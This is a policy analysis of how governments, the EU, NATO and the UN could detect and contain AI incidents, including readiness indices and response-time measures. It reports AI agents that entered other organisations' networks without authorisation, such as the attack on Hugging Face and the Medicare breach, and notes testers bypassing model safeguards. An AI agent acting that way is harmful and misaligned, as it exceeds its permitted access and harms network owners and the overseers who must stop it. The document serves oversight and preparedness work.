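Until a court or the Commission settles this, a developer can contest an order when speed matters most. A recall would also not stop a runaway test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so withdrawing OpenAI's products from Europe would have cut off its customers and left the agents running. An order to reduce the risk, for example by pausing the tests, would have been more useful, but it depends on the Act applying to those tests.

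The office also says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and hold its formal powers in reserve, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). This is a reasonable way to improve a company's safeguards over several months, but it is much too slow for a crisis in which a foreign government may retaliate within days.

### Europe's crisis plans and the defence exclusion

EU governments adopted a plan for large cyber crises in June 2025. Under it, national response teams exchange technical details, and a network of national cyber-crisis authorities called EU-CyCLONe gives senior officials a shared understanding of the crisis. For the most serious crises, the country holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which brings ambassadors, the Commission and other officials together to prepare decisions. Governments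 have used it for the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

These arrangements are useful when an attack crosses several borders, because 27 governments would otherwise have to contact each other separately. But the plan is a recommendation and gives EU institutions no command over national cyber agencies. It also relies mainly on cyber authorities, so the AI Office would have to pass them any warning it received from a developer.

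The AI Act excludes purely military systems, even in a crisis, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If a member's air-defence software misidentified a Russian aircraft, the AI Office could not demand the software's records. The member's government would decide what to tell its partners. The Act does cover systems sold for both civilian and military use, so the office might still learn about a fault in a commercial model that an army also uses.

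### NATO can consult quickly, but only about what it knows

Any NATO member can call for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty when it feels threatened. Poland did so on 10 September 2025, hours after about 20 Russian drones entered its airspace and allied aircraft shot some of them down. The allies met that day, and two days later NATO announced a reinforced air-defence operation along its eastern flank.

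The case shows that NATO can consult within hours, but the consultation came too late to guide the pilots, who had already acted under standing orders. The meeting also did not settle whether the drones had strayed. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied having targets in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course. More autonomous drones would make that dispute harder to resolve, because a software fault would be another possible explanation.

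NATO monitors its own networks for cyberattacks around the clock and passes warnings between allies. Each ally decides for itself whom to blame for an attack. The allies agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, their promise of collective defence, but all 32 would have to agree that a particular attack had done so. This requirement slows the alliance's response, which may be an advantage if the intrusion turns out to be an accident.

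NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes a principle that users must be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and switch it off. This commits allies to building safer equipment, but does not set out whom to call when another country's AI agent enters an allied network. In the annual Cyber Coalition exercise, allies practise cooperating against attacks on networks, which would help with any intrusion. If nobody ordered the agent to attack, allies would also have to decide whether there is an enemy at all.

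Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI brings no fundamentally new vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. She wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Attackers can steal a model, corrupt its training data, blind its sensors or damage its data centre, and people remain the weakest point. The consequences change, however, because interference can impair the alliance's ability to see and decide once commanders rely on AI. Complex systems also fail in ways that look like sabotage, so officers may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack.

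Kunertova also finds that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use. States react to the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not AI was involved. Experts at a workshop in Washington considered an attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded detonating a nuclear weapon to disable the drones' electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable.

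This is a useful correction to the idea that AI makes every clash more likely to turn nuclear. But the participants were policy experts and scholars in an unclassified discussion, and they knew what had attacked them. A real government might not know, and could mistake a software fault for sabotage of its early-warning system. Kunertova accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for such mistakes. In one of her future scenarios, which she considers less likely, AI-enabled forces provoke an adversary into using nuclear weapons for their electromagnetic effects.

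Two of her recommendations could work against each other. She wants allies to agree on escalation thresholds and to authorize commanders in advance to act when time is short. She also wants NATO to deter rivals by hiding its sensitive AI systems in a "black box". Secrecy makes the systems harder to attack, but a rival that knows nothing about them is less likely to believe that one malfunctioned. Advance authority is safest when it covers stopping a system or warning the other side, because an order to strike back could turn a false alarm into a battle.

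### What the UN can do when a great power is involved

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents.

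The briefing presented the problem to the right governments but gave none of them a new duty. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. After the 2025 debate, the Stimson Center observed that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of telegrams.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, for example by imposing sanctions. To do so, it needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The companies behind the known break-ins by AI agents are American, so the United States could veto any order to stop such a break-in. China could do the same for a Chinese company.

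The UN still has some ways to act:

- **Hold a meeting.** Procedural votes are not subject to the veto, so nine members can put an incident on the agenda and make the governments involved explain themselves in public.
- **Go to the General Assembly.** After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council used a procedural vote to call an emergency session. The Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, but it can only recommend, and Russia ignored it.
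- **Mediate.** During the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary-General U Thant exchanged messages with Kennedy and Khrushchev and gave both a way to accept proposals without appearing to yield to the other.
- **Investigate, if the parties cooperate.** A UN team confirmed the use of sarin near Damascus 26 days after the attack of August 2013. The Secretary-General had sent it under an existing mechanism for chemical and biological weapons, and its mandate did not allow it to name the culprit.

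Mediation is the most likely of these to help in time. In the Damascus case, inspectors were already in Syria and had an established test for sarin, yet they needed almost four weeks. An investigation into an AI agent would have no standing mechanism and would need logs from a company that might be in a hostile country.

The UN's directory of cyber contacts may be more useful in the first hours. Since 2024, more than 100 governments have registered diplomats and technical staff whom others can call about a serious cyber incident. A small country without a hotline to Beijing or Washington could at least find the right office. But registration is voluntary, and the directory doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

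The General Assembly has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The panel summarises existing research, starting with a preliminary report in 2026, and may not prescribe policy. It can help governments agree in advance on what AI agents can do. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, told the Security Council that "none can contain" the threat "alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The panel is not set up to examine a live incident, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion.

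### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop an instrument over the next two years. Experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" because some delegations had objected to it.

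About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

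The result changes nothing for containment before 2028. A later agreement could help if it required built-in limits on how long and where weapons can operate, like those in the Pentagon's directive. It would probably do little for detection unless states also agreed to report accidents. The talks cover only lethal weapons, so they leave out a company's hacking agent and software that only advises a commander.

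### Summits, declarations and new organisations

Governments have also held summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed its declaration, and the United States and China were among those that declined. The signatories endorsed human responsibility, testing and training, which could prevent some accidents, but they did not commit to telling each other when one happens.

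The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023, goes a little further on containment. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it promise to be able to detect unintended behaviour in their systems and deactivate any that show it, but nobody checks whether they can. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it has least effect between the states most likely to misread each other.

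The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU belong to an international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, whose members have tested models and agents together. If an agent damaged systems in two member countries, shared methods would help their experts agree on what it had done. The network has no power to demand a company's records, and China is not a member.

China has backed a separate body. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its published aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They include no reporting system or emergency role, so the organization does not so far help detect or contain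 escalation. It could later host a contact point for its members, but this would help with American agents only if the US government or the companies chose to use it.

### Would an international incident body help?

A dedicated body could pass reports from the company that discovers an incident to the foreign government it affects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint response, so that what one country or platform finds can protect others. In the Medicare case, such a body could have removed the delay of about a month between OpenAI's discovery and its email to Australia by forwarding the findings immediately, but it could not have sped up the discovery itself.

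The main objection is that states will not share military data, because it could reveal their weaknesses to a rival. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh exclude military uses from their study, and so do the EU's AI law and the mandate of the UN's AI panel. A body with the same exclusion could miss the incidents most likely to start a war.

Governments dealt with a similar problem in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had acknowledged the disaster only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. When an accident may affect other countries, a state must immediately notify them, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's time, place and nature. Each state must name a contact point that is available at all times. Reporting accidents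 with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though all five permanent members of the Security Council said they would report them.

So military secrecy did not prevent a useful treaty. Governments made notice compulsory for civilian incidents and voluntary for those involving weapons, and they asked for a few facts instead of full technical records. An AI convention could use the same terms to cover the kind of incident that companies caused in 2026, without creating the global regulator that the United States opposes. The planned US–China incident channel could carry the same short notices.

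The comparison is weaker on detection. Radiation crosses borders, and any country with the right instruments can measure it, but an intrusion by an AI agent may leave no trace that the victim notices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes a similar point about nuclear arms control. By measuring neutrons, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no comparable test exists for AI.

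Governments can deny an incident even when it leaves measurable evidence, and they could hide an AI incident more easily. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none admitted to a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility.

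An AI convention would also need a clear trigger for notification. The nuclear convention covers radioactive releases that could affect safety in another state, which experts can estimate from measurements. A practical equivalent would be any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into another government's network, because the developer can check its logs for this without first proving harm. Governments would have to require their companies to report such entries at once so that they could notify other states.

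No intelligence service would report its own spying under this rule, and a hostile government might falsely report an attack as an accident. The body would therefore be most useful when a company causes an accident and both governments involved want to avoid a clash. A prompt notice could give the victim the bad news and an explanation together, as OpenAI's email eventually did for Australia.

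## What do readiness indicators measure, and what do they miss?

Published readiness indicators mostly record whether a government has the laws, agencies and plans it would need in an AI emergency. None of the main ones measures how long the government takes to notice an incident, pass on the warning or stop the AI system involved. A high score is evidence that officials have prepared, but it doesn't establish whether they would act in time.

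### The World Internet Conference assessment

The most relevant assessment came out in November 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It rates how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from the most advanced AI. Researchers searched laws, official websites and other public documents for 130 facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators, and the indicators into six dimensions. Laws and institutions counted if they existed on 31 August 2026. Exercises, investigations and other actions counted if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

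The study grades each country S, A, B, C or D on each indicator, with S the highest. It treats S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements" and does not combine the grades into an overall score or ranking.

| Dimension | Share of grades that were S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 countries) | Resources and oversight for the government's own AI governance (7) |
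| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting risk signals (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
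| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for spotting risk signals, but fewer have them for dealing with an incident. About 40% have them for emergency response, seven for cross-border notification and exercises, and six for incident reporting. These figures seem to suggest that few governments could handle an incident. The grading rules make it doubtful that most would see one coming, despite the higher count for spotting risk signals.

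### What earns a good grade

A country earns an A for incident reporting if it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. For an S, it also needs formal arrangements to share the information, and must either cover near misses or have responded officially to an incident listed in a public database. A country with only the channel or only the legal duty gets a B. The grades don't depend on how soon the report arrived.

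The rule for spotting risk signals is easier to satisfy. An A requires an institution responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, and either regular publication or at least one public warning since 2024. A government can meet these conditions without ever detecting an incident. An agency that publishes a good annual report on AI threats may still be unable to detect an AI agent inside a ministry's network. The gap between 16 countries and six therefore comes partly from the rules, because only incident reporting requires a real case.

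The other rules relevant to a crisis also don't measure speed or quality. To get an A in emergency response, a country needs a plan that covers AI, some record of coordination, review or recovery, and either a real incident or an exercise, however badly the exercise went. An A in cross-border notification requires a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus either an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or a joint warning. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel after the cut-off date, but a signed agreement of that kind could count in a later edition even if messages sent through the channel went unanswered.

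Even so, for several indicators, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no credit for adopting a rule unless they also found a record of officials using it. To earn an A for controls on deployment, for example, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. They also recommend that governments agree on deadlines for responding to incidents, but they don't grade countries on whether they meet any.

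Some countries may be better prepared than their grades suggest. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive government can look less prepared than it is. General cybersecurity rules don't count unless they mention AI. A well-rehearsed plan for any cyberattack, like the one Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used in November, might therefore get no credit even though it would work against an AI agent.

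Most of the people who wrote the report work at Chinese institutions, including Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, though Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge. The contributors included Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. Five of the writers had also worked on *AGILE Index 2025*, an earlier comparison of countries (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). China is among the countries assessed, so the writers had an interest in some of the grades, but outsiders can check the grades because the report gives the rule for every indicator.

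The report excludes military AI, which is a bigger limitation here. A country could earn an S on all 22 indicators even if its armed forces had no way to find out why an air-defence battery had misfired.

### What the better-known indices count

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, uses 69 indicators to rank 195 countries by how far their governments can "harness AI to benefit the public". One of its six pillars, Resilience, includes monitoring new risks to national security, but it also covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI.

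Australia scored a perfect 100 for Policy Capacity, another of the pillars, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Later that year, Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. The delay doesn't contradict the score, because Policy Capacity covers a government's strategy, resources and international engagement, not detection. A high score for "AI readiness" therefore doesn't show that a government is ready for an AI emergency.

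The ranking also partly reflects how open a country is. China rose from 23rd to 8th, but outsiders have little access to data on how it uses AI, and Iida and colleagues think complete data would place it higher still. They also changed the question behind the index since the previous edition, so any change in rank is hard to interpret.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) built its AI Preparedness Index for economic policy. The index, first published in 2024, covers 174 economies and four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It can help predict which economies will adopt AI successfully, but a country could score well without any plan for a runaway AI agent.

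An index from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, comes closer to covering emergencies, though it concerns cybersecurity in general. The current edition, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), grades countries' commitments in law, technology, organisation, training and cooperation, and places 46 countries in the top tier. National officials fill in a questionnaire and attach evidence, which ITU staff then check. The evidence for this edition included more than 30,000 web links and more than 1,000 PDF files, according to ITU. This process can confirm that a country has a response team, but a link to the team's website doesn't show how fast the team works.

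The index is also slow to change. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively plans the report for late 2027. Until the report is published, governments can still cite grades from before 2026, which reflect none of that year's incidents.

The table compares the main categories of each index with the steps from noticing an incident to recovering from it.

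| Step | World Internet Conference | Oxford Insights | IMF | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring duties, risk reports, warnings | Monitoring of new security risks, within one pillar | Nothing specific | National response teams |
| Attribute | Rules on logs and on tracing agents | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Decide | Coordination between agencies | General policy capacity | General quality of government | National strategies and responsible agencies |
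| Communicate | Sharing agreements, joint warnings and exercises | General international cooperation | Nothing specific | Cooperation agreements |
| Stop | Powers to suspend a system, and records of their use | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | National response teams |
| Recover | Records of recovery and review | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | National response teams |

Of the steps in the table, attribution is the one the indices cover least well. Even the World Internet Conference study, which covers the most steps, does not test whether investigators could obtain a foreign company's logs or tell an accident from an attack. No entry in the table measures time, so none of these indices can show whether a government would meet the timing condition.

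### Planning from capabilities

Capability-based planning starts with what a government would need to be able to do, then tests each ability against many possible emergencies. Defence planners have used it since at least the early 2000s. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot version for AI.

The scenarios fall into four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only familiar stories, the scenarios in each group vary by three features, each with two options, which gives eight possible combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anybody intended the harm, whether access to the AI capability was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as unintended, concentrated and autonomous. An earlier American exercise lacked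 this variety. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards it.

A capability in this method combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters first put the capability through three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a generally competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
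- **Necessary:** the response would fail without it, because nothing else could take its place.

Raters then score the power's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Suppose an agent is spreading through hospital networks, and a rater considers the power to cut off the model behind it. The rater might judge the power applicable and necessary but not deployable, because the government would need legal authority and contacts at the company beforehand. The rater might then give it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects.

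A planner can then apply the "no-regret" decision rule, under which a capability passes if it is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. The power in the example passes. The planner sets each capability's priority by the share of scenarios in which it passes, without estimating how likely any scenario is.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. A stricter rule counted a capability only in scenarios where it could change the course of the crisis with tolerable side effects. Containing a deployed model met this rule in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4%. This is plausible because coordination helps in nearly every emergency but rarely stops one by itself.

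Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these rankings as tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Pairing all 65 with the 28 scenarios would give 1,820 combinations, so several experts would have to share the work. Many ratings are informed guesses, because no government has yet faced the scenarios involved. The choice of scenarios also affects the rankings, because each has equal weight, and another team would have chosen different ones. The researchers had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, which are the closest to the incidents of 2026.

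The method has a more basic limit as a readiness indicator. It identifies what governments need but not what any particular government has, so somebody would still have to audit each country. But it does account for timing. Raters divide a scenario into stages, find the first stage at which a government would know enough to act, and consider whether it could still improvise a response before the situation got worse. An audit that included this step would be more informative than another list of laws.

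### Britain's test of itself

The UK government already audits its capabilities, but not against a set of AI scenarios. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment compared preparedness with the worst cases planners consider reasonable, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

This assessment comes closer to measuring performance than any international index does, because officials have to judge whether a capability would cope with a particular emergency. But it is internal. The Cabinet Office says the government is addressing the assessment's "systemic findings" but does not say what they are, so the public cannot tell how well the government did.

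Other British checks could cover AI. An assessment of local emergency planning, including for cyberattacks and telecoms failures, helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office piloted independent panels that will examine the government's plans for the most serious crises. It also planned a 2026 pilot of a cyber resilience index for critical infrastructure.

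British planners may also be starting to consider emergencies further in the future. The Cabinet Office says the national risk assessment now looks two to five years ahead, beyond the two-year limit that Mengesha and colleagues cite. The assessment might therefore include a danger that experts expect in three years, if they can also agree on how likely it is.

### A prepared country that finds out late

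An indicator based on laws, agencies or plans shows only whether they exist. A record of an exercise or a suspension shows that officials have used one of them at least once. To judge performance, we need a result, such as the number of hours between an intrusion and the shutdown that ended it.

A hypothetical country has a national emergency plan that covers AI and assigns roles to each ministry. Its cyber agency monitors AI risks, publishes an annual report and issues warnings. Its law requires companies to report serious AI incidents, including break-ins by their own AI agents, within 15 days of discovery, and it has an online form for these reports. But the country has never held an exercise or handled an AI incident. Under the World Internet Conference rules, it would still earn at least an A for spotting risk signals. It would get a B for both incident reporting and emergency response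 because of its lack of practice.

One day a foreign company's AI agent enters the energy ministry's network and copies files, and the ministry doesn't notice. The company finds the intrusion 20 days later while reviewing its logs. It reports the intrusion to the regulator 13 days after that, within the 15 days it is allowed. The regulator treats the report as a routine filing, so it takes another six days to reach a minister who can act. The ministry closes the agent's access the next day, 40 days after the break-in.

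Everyone obeyed the law, and every part of the system did what its designers had intended. If the government publishes a record of this failure, the country would look better prepared, with its grade for incident reporting rising from B to A and its grade for emergency response also rising to A. Both grades would rise because the government has now handled a real incident.

A low grade for a well-documented country is still a useful warning, because a country with no reporting channel or no legal power to act will probably do worse than one that has both. A high grade is much weaker evidence, since a fast response requires more than a law and a plan.

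### Measures that would show performance

The same imaginary case can provide four measures that a government could publish.

| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The agent enters the network | Anybody detects it | 20 days |
| Time to notify | Somebody detects it | The affected government receives a report | 13 days |
| Time to reach a decision-maker | The government receives the report | An official who can act learns of it | 6 days |
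| Time to stop | That official learns of it | The activity ends | 1 day |

Timing each stage separately helps a government decide what to fix. Reducing the legal deadline from 15 days to three would save ten days in this case, but the intrusion would still last 30. Half of the original delay came before anybody knew there was something to report. When the victim detects an intrusion before the developer does, the government should also measure how long it takes to attribute it.

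When measuring response times, the starting point matters as much as the result. A company that starts counting only when it confirms an incident, which is also when New York's 72-hour deadline starts, can report a short response time even if it failed to notice the incident for months.

Averages can also hide the worst failures. Suppose testers send 20 harmless agents into government networks and staff notice 12 of them, typically within two days. A published average of two days would leave out the eight agents that nobody noticed. A better measure would be the share found within a week, here 60%. Another advantage of tests like this over real incidents is that the testers know exactly how many intrusions there were and when each began.

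Mandiant, an American security company, reports each year the median time that intruders spend in its clients' networks before somebody discovers them. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Part of that drop came from criminals who announce themselves by demanding a ransom, so it overstates how much better defenders became at detecting intruders. A government using this measure would need to separate incidents that its own staff detected from those that a company or an attacker revealed.

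Real incidents involving AI agents are still too rare and varied to provide all the evidence on readiness, so some of it has to come from exercises. A government could publish the share of faults from each exercise that it had fixed a year later. Britain's experience with Exercise Cygnus shows why that share matters. But officials could raise it by fixing the easy faults first. If they fixed 18 of 20, they could report 90% even if nobody could yet reach the developer at night and nobody had authority to halt its agent. Governments should therefore count serious faults separately, and count a fault as fixed only when a second exercise confirms it.

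Britain may soon provide a model for publishing exercise results. The Cabinet Office aims to release a report in winter 2026 on Exercise PEGASUS, the country's largest pandemic exercise. A similar report on an AI exercise could give the time each warning took to reach a minister.

Any of these measures could distort behaviour if officials' careers depended on it. A regulator judged only on how quickly it stops incidents might shut down systems it should leave running, including ones that hospitals and defenders use. The simplest protection is to publish the number of unnecessary shutdowns alongside response times.

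### Would publication help an adversary?

Publishing these figures could help a hostile state. If it learned that a ministry usually takes ten days to notice an intruder, it would know roughly how long its spies could work undisturbed. An air-defence command's decision time would be even more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to plan a strike that ended before anyone could respond.

Mengesha and colleagues consider a similar objection to listing the capabilities a government lacks. They reply that their scenarios come from published sources, that the list describes government functions rather than ways to attack, and that a capable adversary could work out the gaps anyway. Their reply is a good defence of their own list but is less convincing for measured delays, which an adversary can't easily infer and could use directly.

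But governments already admit some weaknesses. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* repeats a public finding that the cyber risk to government is "critically high". In January 2025, the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the security of 58 critical government systems. A committee of the UK Parliament has urged the government to avoid being "unduly opaque" about security and asked for annual progress reports on its resilience plans.

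A reasonable compromise would be to combine results from all civilian agencies and publish them a year late in broad bands, such as under a day, under a week or longer. Auditors could see the exact figures. Military results could go to a few legislators with security clearance, who could say publicly whether the armed forces had met their targets. An adversary would learn little about any one network, while voters and allies could see whether the delays were getting shorter.

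Publishing readiness indicators could also make a crisis less dangerous. If a rival knew that American developers usually needed a week to trace a stray AI agent, it would have less reason to interpret silence as a sign of guilt.

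## Is preparedness improving, and fast enough?

Governments test more AI models than they did in 2023, and several have gained money, staff or legal powers. There is much less evidence that they would notice or stop an incident sooner. Progress is also uneven. Britain's testing institute has more than tripled its technical staff since 2024, while the main American civilian cyber agency is still much smaller than it was in January 2025. Meanwhile, AI's cyber abilities have grown faster than the British institute first estimated.

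### What governments say has improved

Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), makes the boldest claim, calling the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security. The ministry cites AISI's tests of more than 30 advanced models, its access agreements with the major developers and its technical staff of over 100. The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that companies' safeguards are improving, although testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way.

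The October 2026 budget will give AISI an extra £120 million and put £60 million into a National Cyber Shield in which AI agents help to defend networks, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the investment would help Britain stay "one step ahead" of people who want to use AI to do harm. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the government will also spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

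The White House announced on 25 November that the cyber agency CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to hire over 400 more. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House will also move its own cyber teams under two national security councils to ensure "effective integration" of government programmes. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* says the White House also cited Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and tests of advanced models with companies.

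The European Commission points to its new enforcement powers and the experts who will help it use them. A panel of 60 independent specialists has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with problems caused by AI bots.

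Chinese leaders have mostly described a system they are still building. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China needed to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Officials can cite the national emergency plan that names AI incidents, a revised AI safety framework from September 2025 and an amended Cybersecurity Law.

Nearly all of this evidence is about resources and powers. In 2026, Australia had an AI Safety Institute and a capable signals agency, but it still learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

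### Money and staff

| Body | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, which tests models for the US government | $10 million, fiscal 2024 | $10 million, fiscal 2026 | Flat |
| CISA | About 3,300 staff, January 2025 | Nearly 1,000 below that, November 2026 | Down, with recent hiring |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 30 researchers, May 2024 | More than 100 technical staff, March 2026 | Up |
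| EU AI Office | Founded in 2024 | About 145 staff, August 2026 | Up |

CAISI's budget has not grown in three fiscal years. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise it to $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agrees that more money would help.

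The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor resigned in July after three months and that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

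Outsiders can no longer easily judge CAISI's work. Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June, though a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared on AISI's website in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials have also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the findings, while others hope for more influence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In a crisis, direct access to the White House could save time, but a rival government would have less reason to trust the centre's account of an accident.

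CISA lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, shrinking from about 3,300 people in January to 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The administration said restructuring would refocus the agency on its core duties. But in November, the agency's acting director told staff that the cuts had limited its ability to support national security and that about 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant, according to a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive.

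The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed eliminating another 867 CISA positions, including 120 of the 145 in the division that manages partnerships with industry and foreign governments, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. In June, however, the homeland security secretary said he wanted to recruit about 600 people. If the remaining 400 all join and nobody leaves, CISA will still have nearly 600 fewer people than in January 2025, or nearly 400 fewer if the latest count left out the 200 already recruited.

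Staffing numbers alone don't show how much expertise CISA lost. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in May that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on AI-enabled hacking, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). New recruits will also need time to rebuild contacts with companies and allies, which matter when a warning has to reach another country.

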